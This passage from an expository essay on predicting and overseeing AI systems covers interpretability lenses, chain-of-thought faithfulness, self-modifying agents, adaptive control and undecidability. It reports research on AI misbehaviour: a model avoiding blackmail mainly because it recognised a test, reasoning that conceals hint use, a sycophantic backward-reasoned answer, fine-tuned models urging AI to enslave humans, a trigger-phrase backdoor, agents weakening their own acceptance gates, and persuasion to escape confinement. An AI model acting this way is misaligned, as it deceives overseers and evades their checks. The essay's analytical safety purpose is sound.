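where the derivative measures how a small nudge to h shifts the last layer at the same word and at later ones. The average is taken over many positions in 1,000 texts. It removes effects peculiar to one context and leaves a general tendency to say the word. Multiplying the activations from a new prompt by J gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say.

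Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it shows up in the lens partway through the network. Replacing the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers could also replace "France" with "China" and get the matching capital, language, continent and currency, which suggests that the network uses the same stored pattern to answer several different questions.

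The lens picks out a small part of the model's activations, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. It accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer. To test how much it matters, they split the patterns for various concepts into a portion inside the J-space and a much larger remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to change its answer by swapping in part of another concept's pattern. Swapping the J-space portions put the substitute among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders.

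However, the rest of the network also affects the model's behaviour. When the researchers removed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and picked facts out of passages about as well as before, but it lost almost all of its ability to do multi-step reasoning. In another trial, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language of a Spanish passage as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish. A designer who read only the lens would have predicted the wrong language for the continuation.

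The basic lens covers only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a start on checking the method independently.

Even so, the lens can expose a weakness in ordinary testing. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which an email assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed patterns of that sort, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. The suppression may have had other effects, so the result does not establish how the model would behave in a real office. It does suggest that the model had avoided blackmail partly because the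 scenario looked like a test, which nobody could have learned from its replies alone.

### What a model writes on the way to an answer

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a passage of working in ordinary language, before their final answer. It looks like the explanation designers want, and on hard problems the model may need the written steps as working memory. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere argued that developers should preserve this source of information, which they called valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. Further training could make the text less informative, and new designs could move more of the working into activations that nobody can read directly.

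A model's chain of thought does not always report what determined its answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same question with and without a hint, such as a note attributing a particular answer to a professor. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

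Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal computation behind one misleading chain of thought. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, that five times this was 4, and that the user was right. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's 4 to a cosine that would produce it. The cosine is about 0.755 (with the angle in radians), which makes the answer 3. Someone who saw only the written working would have noticed an arithmetic error, but not what caused it.

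These experiments weaken the case for using the chain of thought as an explanation more than the case for using it as a warning system. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but a long and complicated plan may be difficult to carry out without written steps. The chain of thought may be becoming less useful as a warning system too, since Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's own tests from September 2026 as showing "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in its GPT-6 Astra model.

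### Does an explanation help to predict?

The Dallas experiment tested a prediction based on the graph, that California features would lead to Sacramento. But that prediction was about the result of altering the network, and designers would usually rather know what an unaltered network will do with an unfamiliar input.

Li and colleagues trained 270 small networks to judge strings of brackets, using examples that two rules could explain. One rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires proper nesting, so that no bracket closes before it opens. The string (()) passes both rules and (() fails both, but ))(( passes only the counting rule. No string of that last type appeared in training. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so their scores did not show which rule they had learned.

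On the unfamiliar strings, some networks counted brackets, some checked the nesting, and a few looked only at the first bracket. Those few can't have been using such a crude rule on the familiar strings, or they would have failed the earlier tests. Networks with two or three layers could learn either to count or to check the nesting, depending partly on the random numbers that started their training. A designer could therefore know the architecture, the data and the test scores without knowing which rule a network had learned.

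The researchers then used only the familiar strings to examine the networks' attention heads, the components that determine how much weight a network gives to each earlier symbol. Networks with a head that tracked violations of the nesting rule usually went on to apply that rule to the unfamiliar strings. Examining the heads therefore helped predict how a network would treat unfamiliar strings, which the test scores had not done.

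Li and colleagues tested whether those heads carried out the nesting rule by forcing them to spread their attention evenly. For one type of head, this made the networks worse at applying the rule, as expected. For the more common type, it made them better, so those heads were a sign of the rule but also an obstacle to it. The same interference reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so tests on familiar data would have suggested that the heads hardly mattered.

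Internal evidence can therefore support a forecast even when the obvious causal explanation is wrong. But Li and colleagues had hundreds of networks to compare and knew both of the main rules in advance, whereas the designers of a large language model usually have one network and no such list of rules.

There is also some evidence from language models. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, identified the mechanism a model used when it answered familiar questions correctly. They then predicted whether its answers to unfamiliar questions would be right by checking whether it used the same mechanism. Across five tasks, features with a causal role predicted correctness better than features without one. This method predicts whether an outcome meets a condition, which is often what designers need, but they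 have to find the mechanism first.

Another success came from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which examined how a language model tracks the length of a line of text. The researchers worked out from the attention patterns what would disrupt the count, then designed character sequences that did so. This resembles an engineer predicting where a bridge will crack, though it covers one narrow skill.

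*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting such failures on unfamiliar inputs in general as a significant challenge. Ruling out a behaviour altogether is even harder, because it requires a claim about every input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that researchers have proved limits on the accuracy of a one-layer network on an artificial task, with great difficulty, and judges comparable proofs for large general systems to be well out of reach. Any such proof would also apply only to the weights the researchers had examined, and further training changes those weights.

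### Building models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should avoid using black boxes for important decisions instead of trying to explain them. Rudin's reason is that a separate explanation can't be entirely faithful, because if it matched the original model in every case, it could replace it. If the explanation matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person affected by a decision may not know whether theirs is one of them. A similar objection applies to circuit tracing, since its stand-in agreed with a small model on only half of the test prompts before the researchers added corrections.

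Rudin instead proposes training models that people can read from the start. One such model predicts that someone will be arrested again within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that this rule is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts that can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information. Anyone can work out its prediction in advance on paper, so a defendant could dispute the result if the court had miscounted the offences. The rule can still be unfair or wrong about who will be arrested.

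Rudin gives strong evidence that readable models can be as capable as black boxes when the inputs are records such as age and number of offences, so a court or bank that prefers a black box should have to show what it gains. The usual objection, that readable models are less capable, is much stronger for language. The inputs to the arrest rule already mean something to a person, but a single word in a letter may mean little without the others, and nobody has written a short list of rules that can hold a conversation or repair a program. Developers who want those abilities currently have to accept networks that they cannot read.

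A bank can combine the approaches by having a language model extract an applicant's income and debts from their letters, then applying a published rule to those figures. Anyone can check the rule, and they can also check the figures against the letters as long as there are few enough applicants.

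## What changes when the system modifies itself?

Forecasting from old tests assumes that the system has not changed in any way that matters. Once a system edits its own scaffold or weights, its designers need a reason from outside those tests to keep trusting them. If the bank's chatbot corrects a spelling mistake in its greeting, the old tests of its answers about overdraft fees are probably still good, because the greeting is unlikely to affect those answers. Designers who cannot read a network often cannot make such an argument about a change to its weights.

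### Following a system that changes

Engineers who measure changing systems usually let old data fade. Suppose the bank scores each reply 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and updates its estimate of the chatbot's accuracy after every reply:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × latest score.

The number 0.99 is called the forgetting factor. Each score counts 0.99 times as much as the one after it. If the latest score has a weight of 1, the weights of all the scores add up to 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the estimate has a memory of about 100 samples.

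Suppose the chatbot gets 90% of 10,000 replies right, and then an update lowers its accuracy to 70%. After 100 more replies, the plain average of all replies is still 89.8%, while the fading estimate has dropped to about 77%. The fading estimate is still above 70% because 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its weight comes from the old version's replies.

Giving older replies less weight makes the estimate less precise. Even if the chatbot never changes, chance typically moves the fading estimate by about 2 percentage points either way, compared with 0.3 points for a plain average of 10,000 replies. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the estimate catches up about ten times faster but varies by about 7 points. Unless the bank collects replies much faster than the chatbot changes, it must choose between a precise estimate of past behavior and a rough estimate of current behavior. Rare failures are the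 hardest to estimate, because 100 replies without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

### A hundred small changes

Suppose testers have established that the chatbot never reveals one customer's balance to another. Each change to the chatbot preserves this property with a probability of 0.99, independently of the other changes. The chance that the property survives 100 changes is then

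0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or about 37%. It falls below half at the 69th change. An agent that edits itself four times an hour would make 100 changes in about a day.

The obvious remedy is to test again after every change and undo any change that fails. If the new tests catch nine breakages in ten, only about one change in 1,000 causes unnoticed damage, and the chance of surviving 100 changes rises to about 90%. But by the rule of three, bounding the failure rate at one in 1,000 takes 3,000 tests with no failures, so retesting after each of 100 changes takes 300,000. Retesting also does little about faults that tests are unlikely to find, such as abuse triggered by one six-word phrase.

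Ren and colleagues describe improvements to the scaffold as faster and "more easily reversible" than improvements to the model, although developers can save old weights too. They trace the idea of automatic reversal to Jürgen Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm of the 1990s, which backtracks through a system's changes to its own policy and undoes those that have not led to faster long-term reward. But restoring an earlier version does not reverse actions the system has already taken, such as sending an email or making a payment. A person or program also has to notice the fault, and by then later changes may depend on the faulty one.

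The 37% figure assumes that the changes break the property independently of one another. Without that assumption, if each change still has a 1% chance of breaking the property, the chance of survival could be anything from 0 to 99%. It is 99% if all the changes rely on one shared component that has a 1% chance of being faulty, and a fault would make every change break the property. It is 0 if exactly one of the 100 changes is certain to break the property and nobody knows which.

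Something like the second case can happen when an agent tidies up its code. Suppose the chatbot has ten checks, each of which is enough on its own to stop it from revealing customers' balances. The agent can delete nine of them as redundant without failing a test, but deleting the tenth exposes every customer's balance.

If an agent makes 100 independent changes to itself and each is 99% safe, it has about a 37% chance of surviving them all. For a 90% chance, each change has to be about 99.9% safe. These figures aren't forecasts for any real agent, but they show how strong the evidence for each change has to be if the changes are going to continue.

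### Controllers that adjust their own settings

Control engineers have worked on self-adjusting machines since the 1950s. An autopilot compares the motion the pilot asked for with the motion that occurred, and moves the control surfaces in proportion to the difference. The proportion is called the gain. A high gain corrects errors quickly, but if it is too high, the autopilot over-corrects and the aircraft oscillates. The best gain in thick air at low speed may be wrong at the edge of space, so an adaptive controller changes its own gain during the flight.

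This is a very limited kind of self-modification, since a fixed rule changes a few numbers whose purpose the designers know. Even so, it was hard to guarantee that such controllers would behave as intended. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved several of them stable. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues showed that these proofs relied on assumptions that real machines do not meet. For example, the designer had to know the machine's relative degree, roughly the number of integrations between its input and its output, but every physical system has some fast dynamics that its model leaves out, such as the flexing of a wing.

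Rohrs and colleagues traced the danger to the rule that changes the settings. In a simple version, a setting k changes at a rate of w × e, where e is the error and w is a signal that the controller measures. Suppose a faint hum gets into both, so that w contains c sin ωt and e contains a sin ωt. Their product, ac sin² ωt, is never negative and has an average of ac/2. The setting therefore grows by about

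ac/2 per second

for as long as the hum continues. If both amplitudes are 0.1, it grows by 0.005 a second, or 18 an hour.

This growth in the gain is unrelated to how the machine ought to behave. It continues until it excites the fast dynamics missing from the model, and the machine can then become unstable. The account of this last stage was partly heuristic, so Rohrs and colleagues supported it with simulations. They concluded that a persistent disturbance of any frequency, even the 60-hertz hum of mains electricity, could destabilise the controllers, and that engineers could not use the existing algorithms "with confidence in practical designs".

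Not everyone considered this settled. When the paper appeared in a journal (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), the editor noted that it had been under discussion for years, and a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström followed it.

### The X-15 accident

By then, adaptive control had played a part in a fatal accident. The X-15 was an American rocket-powered research aircraft that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. Only one of the three built had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the controller measured oscillations at the frequencies where instability was likely to appear. It lowered the gains if the oscillations grew too large and raised them otherwise, which kept the gains close to the highest stable level throughout the flight. Pilots generally rated this aircraft as highly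 as the other two or higher, especially during re-entry.

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 broke up on its 65th flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

Later engineering analyses assign the self-adjusting controller a smaller part in the crash than one might expect. According to NASA (2015), the trouble began with a motor in an experiment on the wing. The experiment had flown on an X-15 before without incident, but at lower altitudes. In the thinner air higher up, a high-voltage component in the motor caused arcing, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical systems. One important instrument did not show which mode it was in, and the ground staff did not tell Adams about faults they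 assumed he knew about.

The aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet, at nearly five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin that followed but was then in a steep dive. The controller then went into a limit cycle, a sustained oscillation that prevented the aircraft from pulling out. NASA concluded that the controller "contributed" to the accident. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also gives weight to the electrical and instrument failures, because they affected the pilot's decisions.

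Dydek and colleagues had earlier offered a simpler explanation. In a simulation, they made one control surface lose 80% of its effectiveness and got a similar drift in heading, a spinning dive and a limit cycle, though not the recovery from the spin. They had no recorded data from the flight and assumed the 80% loss, so their simulation shows only a possible cause. A modern adaptive controller survived the same simulated failure, but their claim that it would have brought every X-15 flight home safely goes well beyond this evidence.

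The aircraft's 64 earlier flights could show only that its chance of being lost on a similar flight was probably below about 5%, and adding the experiment made the last flight less similar. Yet the limit cycle was predictable. NASA's reviewers analysed it with describing functions, an early twentieth-century technique for working out when a nonlinear controller will oscillate. Jeb Orr, one of the reviewers, thinks that designers who relied only on simulation "may not have found this case". People could understand this controller well enough to predict a failure that its successful flights had not revealed.

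### How control engineers restored guarantees

According to the IEEE Control Systems Society's timeline (2021), after these instabilities were discovered, researchers first modified the controllers to counteract them. They then proved that the behaviour of some adaptive systems stays within bounds if the disturbances do. Guaranteed margins of robustness came later.

Most of the modifications restrict adaptation. A common one, the dead zone, stops the controller from adapting when the error is small enough to be noise. Leakage constantly pulls each setting back towards a chosen value. If the hum raises a setting by 0.005 a second and leakage removes 1% of its value each second, the setting levels off at 0.5, where the two rates are equal. Projection keeps the settings inside a region the designers chose beforehand. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy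 and colleagues used projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics, though only for linear systems that do not change over time and whose internal states the controller can measure.

The controller gives up some freedom in each case. With leakage, for instance, a setting drifts away from its best value even when there is no hum. NASA made a similar compromise for its Space Launch System rocket by adding a simple adaptive component to a conventional controller with fixed gains. It designed the component so that engineers could relate it to the usual stability margins. In 2013, NASA tested it on an F/A-18 jet over more than 100 launch-like trajectories.

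### Why changes to weights spread

These remedies depend on knowing what each setting does, but developers do not know this for most of the weights in a neural network. When a network stores several features in the same weights, it is also hard to change one feature without affecting the others.

Suppose the small network from earlier, which stores French, cooking and code as directions 120 degrees apart, sets the formality of its answers by multiplying its two stored numbers by two weights and adding the results. Developers want more formal answers about cooking, so they train it on cooking texts until the formality score for those texts has risen by 1. This changes the two weights by (−0.5, 0.87), which is the cooking direction. A French text is stored as (1, 0), so its score falls by 0.5, and the score for code falls by about the same amount. The network is now less formal in two subjects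 that were not in the training data. If each feature had its own number, training on cooking would not have changed the other two scores.

A single line in a scaffold can also have wide effects, especially if it is an instruction that the model reads before every reply. But a developer can at least read the line and search for whatever uses it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known example in large models comes from Betley and colleagues in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, using 6,000 requests for code answered with code that had security flaws and no warning about them. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, and some proposed that AI should enslave humans. The original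 model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a class on computer security, so flawed code alone did not cause it. In another version, the flaws appeared only when a request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers almost exclusively when the phrase was present, so someone who tested it without knowing the phrase would have found very little wrong.

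Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, cite later work that reproduced the effect in simpler set-ups and with other training data, including examples of gaming a stated metric instead of doing the task. But they doubt that these models have adopted a stable set of bad aims. They put 175 clear questions to each model 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If a share p of the answers falls into each position, the spread is

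H = −Σ p ln p,

and e^H is the effective number of positions. An even split between two positions gives 2.

Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 different positions per question, while the worst of the fine-tuned models averaged about 2.5. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to describe itself 20 times, it took the same position every time, but the version fine-tuned on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Another model, trained on harmless facts that together match Hitler's biography, was supposed to have taken on Hitler's persona, but it was as likely to mention Hitler when users asked who they themselves were as when they asked who it was. Some of this incoherence may be due to general damage to the models' abilities, because the two least coherent models also lost 16 and 20 points on a test of school mathematics.

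This criticism makes the experiments less useful as a model of an AI that consistently pursues bad aims. But it is still hard to predict what a system will do after training itself, since a model that used to give one answer may now give any of several. A coding agent could end up in this situation by accident if it trained on its own successful solutions and some of them had passed the tests through a trick. Those solutions would resemble the metric-gaming examples, and designers who retested only the agent's coding would miss any change in its other behaviour.

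Mixing ordinary data into fine-tuning may be a fairly easy precaution. Graham and colleagues also fine-tuned models on economics answers with a political slant, and adding ordinary data restored the models' coherence to its original level. They ran only a few trials, so this may not work for other kinds of training.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Designers may be unable to predict what a model will learn even if they read all of its training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, its answer was the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. A teacher fine-tuned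 on insecure code passed on misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation helps to explain why. Suppose the teacher's weights equal the student's plus a small change δ. For any input, their outputs differ by about g·δ, where g measures how strongly the output responds to each weight. A training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by η(g·δ)g, where η is the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we multiply the change by δ, which gives

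η(g·δ)².

Because a square cannot be negative, the step moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at worst sideways, even if the input is a list of numbers and the difference between the models concerns owls. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. The argument holds only if the two sets of weights start close together, which they don't if the models have different origins.

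Many developers use one model to write training data for the next. If the successor starts from the same weights as the first model, it may inherit an unwanted trait even if developers remove every suspicious sentence from the data. It would probably be safer to record which model wrote each piece of data, or to start the successor from a different base. However, the same calculation applies to traits that designers want to keep, so this inheritance could make some properties of a successor easier to predict. The researchers deliberately gave their teacher models strong traits, and ordinary training may pass on much less.

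### A limit on what the system can become

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when a learning system can keep changing itself without losing the statistical guarantees of learning. They divide self-modification along five axes.

| Axis | What the system changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How it learns | A new schedule for the size of training steps |
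| Representational | Which functions it can express | An added store of documents to consult |
| Architectural | How information flows through it | A planner placed in front of the model |
| Substrate | The machine and memory it runs on | A move to a computer with less memory |
| Metacognitive | How it chooses and approves changes | A new rule for which edits to try |

Their answer depends on capacity, which they measure with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of cases for which a family of models can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For example, the family of rules that answer yes to every number above some threshold has a capacity of 1. Such a rule can give either answer for a single number, but no threshold gives yes for 3 and no for 5. If the rules instead depend on the sign of a polynomial of degree d, the capacity is d + 1.

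If a family of models has so much capacity that it can match every possible pattern of answers to 1,000 questions, then finding a model in it that matches the correct answers is no evidence that the model will get the next question right.

An agent that modifies itself has no fixed family. Wang and colleagues therefore consider every model that the agent's own policy could lead it to become, and prove that

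learning is guaranteed if and only if this whole reachable family has a finite capacity K.

"Guaranteed" here means that a fixed number of examples is enough, with high probability, to find a model almost as accurate as the best in the family, whatever the distribution of the data.

Suppose an agent starts with a capacity of K = 10 and doubles K with each change, while its designers keep a test set of n = 100,000 examples. With 95% confidence, the gap between a model's test error and its true error is at most about √((K + 3)/n), ignoring a constant factor.

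| Changes | Capacity | Largest gap between test error and true error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 percentage point |
| 5 | 320 | 6 points |
| 10 | 10,240 | 32 points |
| 15 | 327,680 | Over 100 points, so no limit at all |

Keeping the gap at its original size for ten changes would take about 79 million test examples. Each change may well look like an improvement, because a larger family of models that includes the old family can always fit the available data at least as well. Even edits with no effect can look good if an agent tries enough of them. If it tests 1,000 versions on 100 questions each, and every version has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the best will probably score about 66%.

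Wang and colleagues propose a two-gate rule for deciding which self-modifications to accept. The first gate accepts a change only if it lowers the error on separate test data by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest gap between test error and true error, and τ is the improvement the designers want. The threshold includes 2ε because the old model's test error may be too high by ε while the new one's is too low by the same amount. The second gate accepts a change only if the new models belong to a family the designers fixed in advance, with a capacity no greater than K. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ.

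This safety requires the gate to reject small improvements. With K = 100 and the same 100,000 test examples, ε is about 3.2 percentage points. If the designers want a real improvement of 1 point, a change has to lower the test error by 7.4 points. An agent that starts with a test error of 30% can therefore pass the gate at most four times, since each pass removes at least 7.4 points.

The cap also has to apply to the whole family of programs the agent could reach. A family that contains only one fixed program has a capacity of 0, because it can give only one pattern of answers. An agent could keep moving between such families and pass a size check every time, even though the programs it could reach might together match any pattern.

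### How far the theorem applies

Wang and colleagues assume that the data come independently from a distribution that never changes, that the test data are separate from the training data, and that the loss from any one mistake has an upper limit. They analyse one axis at a time, so an agent that changes several at once needs a cap on everything it could reach by combining them. They also assume that the agent makes a change only if it can prove that the change immediately increases its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. Few deployed agents meet all these conditions. For instance, the bank's customers may ask different questions once the chatbot starts to answer differently. As with the early proofs about adaptive controllers, the conclusion may be correct but not apply to the system in use.

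The theorem is also about worst-case guarantees, so losing the guarantee does not mean that learning fails. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better than such bounds suggest. No real agent has infinite capacity, either. A system with a gigabyte of editable code and weights can take at most 2 to the power of 8 billion forms, which limits its capacity to 8 billion, but that limit is still far too large for the 100,000 test examples to guarantee anything. Designers have to compare the size of the reachable family with the amount of data they have, and they do not yet have a good way to measure that size for an agent that can write its own programs.

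The two gates protect average performance on the error the designers measure. A change could pass both gates and still make the chatbot reveal a customer's balance in one of every million replies, unless the designers count such a reply as an extremely large error. Doing that would raise the upper limit on the loss, so they would need far more test data to get the same precision.

The rule also fails if the agent can edit the gates. An agent that gains from a proposed change also gains from weakening the rule that blocks it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a further gate could check changes to the first two, but that gate would need protection too, and they do not claim to have solved this regress. Designers can stop the regress by running the gates on a separate computer that the agent cannot write to. The guarantee then depends on that computer's security as well as on the statistics.

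## Do theorems of computer science rule out predicting a program's behaviour?

A statistical gate accepts or rejects a change based on how the changed system scores on test data. Designers would learn more from a program that could read the new code and predict what that code will do. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly for all code, and some researchers take this to mean that nobody can predict an advanced AI.

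### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide, from a program's code and an input, whether the program will halt, meaning that it eventually stops running. Turing proved that no algorithm gives the correct answer for every program and every input. If a program does halt, running it will eventually show this. But a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or run forever.

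Suppose an algorithm H could always determine correctly whether a program halts on a given input. A programmer could use H to write a program D, which takes the code of any program, uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own code, and then does the opposite, running forever if H answers yes and stopping if H answers no. When D is given its own code, H's answer about D is therefore wrong, so no algorithm can always answer correctly.

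Henry Gordon Rice generalised this result in a dissertation of 1951. Rice's theorem is that

if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm correctly decides, for every program, whether it has that property.

A property of a program's behaviour depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, so two programs that always give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Does this program ever output the letter X?" Having fewer than 100 lines, by contrast, is a property of the program's text, and a computer can easily check it.

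Suppose a company sells a checker that always answers this question correctly. We could use it to solve the halting problem. To find out whether some program P halts on an input i, we write a new program Q with two instructions:

1. Run P on i and throw away anything it prints.
2. Print X.

Q reaches its second instruction only if P halts on i, so Q prints X exactly when P halts on i. Without running Q, we can give its code to the checker and learn from the answer whether P halts on i. Since no algorithm can determine this for every P and i, the company's checker must sometimes be wrong or fail to answer.

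Even very short programs can be hard to predict. Suppose program P goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and remains unproven, is that no such number exists. If program Q runs P and then prints X, a checker that could determine whether Q prints X would settle the conjecture.

### From halting to harm

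The best-known application to AI is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which argues that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The proof in the paper's 2016 version is the argument about Q, except that after running P on i, the program carries out an operation that harms humans. It does harm exactly when P halts on i, so no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether running the program will harm anyone.

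That result is about all programs taken together. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the superintelligence could simulate any other program and that its language includes at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that nobody can compute when to stop it.

The first assumption is reasonable, but many harmless systems meet it. A web browser can run any program that a page contains, yet its makers don't need to predict what each program will compute to keep it from reading the user's files, because they give it no instruction for doing so. The proof therefore depends heavily on the harmful operation, which a designer might be able to remove. Removing it is harder when a system talks to people, since the system might persuade someone to do the harm. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) cites five experiments in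 which Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper over chat to release him, succeeding in three.

Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment very strictly. The control must stop the system whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise, so a control that also stops some harmless actions does not count. The bank's £10,000 limit stops some harmless payments, but it is still useful. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument does not rule out practical work on the foundations of safety.

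In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy cites the same theorems as supporting evidence, alongside a proof by contradiction that does not use them. He describes Rice's theorem as showing that no effective method can decide whether "a program" will exhibit a particular behaviour. This omits the key condition that the method must work for every program. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) makes a similar error when it infers from the halting problem that computers inherently cannot predict the outcome of their algorithms before running them. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one by one takes a million steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives its output, 500,000,500,000, in three steps without running the program.

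Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue from Turing's and Gödel's theorems that any sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable and that perfect alignment with human values is unattainable. They also had language models debate ten ethical topics and instructed some participants to disrupt any consensus. The debates measured how readily models changed their stated opinions, so they do not test the mathematical claim.

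### From every program to this program

As Fox points out, Rice's theorem rules out a single method for deciding whether any given program has a property, but it does not rule out deciding this for a particular program. Yampolskiy (2020) accepts in *On Controllability of AI* that a program as simple as a fixed noughts and crosses player can be verified from its source code. The board has nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions to check.

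A harder example is the busy beaver contest, which Alfonseca and colleagues use to illustrate how difficult prediction is. Contestants compare very simple machines of the same size and look for the one that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it halts. The best machine found with five internal states halts after 47,176,870 steps. When the 2016 version of their paper appeared, researchers believed that about 40 other machines of that size would run forever but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration proved which five-state machines halt. No general method solves the halting problem, but people solved it for every machine of this size by using different methods on different groups. No one has yet done this for six-state machines.

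It can be impossible to prove how an individual program will behave. One example is a program that works through every consequence of the standard axioms of mathematics and stops if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program never stops, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem nobody can prove this from those axioms alone. Nothing suggests that a bank's chatbot is a program of this kind, although its designers can't rule out that some questions about its behaviour are just as hard to answer.

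Designers have an advantage in predicting a program's behaviour because they can choose which programs to build. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification. They usually make this possible by restricting how the program is written. For example, many programming languages reject any program that might try to add a number to a word. The compiler rejects such an instruction even in code that never runs, so programmers lose some harmless programs in return for a guarantee that the rest will not make this error.

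Alfonseca and colleagues reply that verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence would need to be much less restricted to help with epidemics or poverty. They are probably right about verifying the whole system, but designers can verify a small part that controls what the rest can do. The program that enforces the bank's payment limit is small enough to verify, and the proof would hold for any agent, as long as there is no other route to the payment system.

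Melo and colleagues generalise this arrangement. A judge program examines each output of an AI and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless one, so the combined system always satisfies the judge. They admit that the main difficulty is writing the judge. A payment limit is easy to express in code, but nobody knows how to write a program that recognises harm in general.

Yampolskiy's further objection concerns the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, which he studies because he expects that people will eventually have to face it. Designers can choose a checkable program today, but a system that writes its own successor also chooses whether that successor is checkable. Designers could require the system to prove each change safe and reject any change without a proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, since the checker only has to confirm that each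 step follows from earlier ones. But the system would have to give up good changes that it cannot prove safe, and these may include nearly all good changes to the weights of a large network.

### Why finiteness helps so little

Unlike Turing's machines, real computers have limited memory. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word, and its developers limit the length of the prompt and the reply, so it always halts. The number of possible prompts is also finite, so a designer could in principle run the model on every one and check the probabilities of its replies.

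In practice this is hopeless. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the words and fragments of words it works with, has

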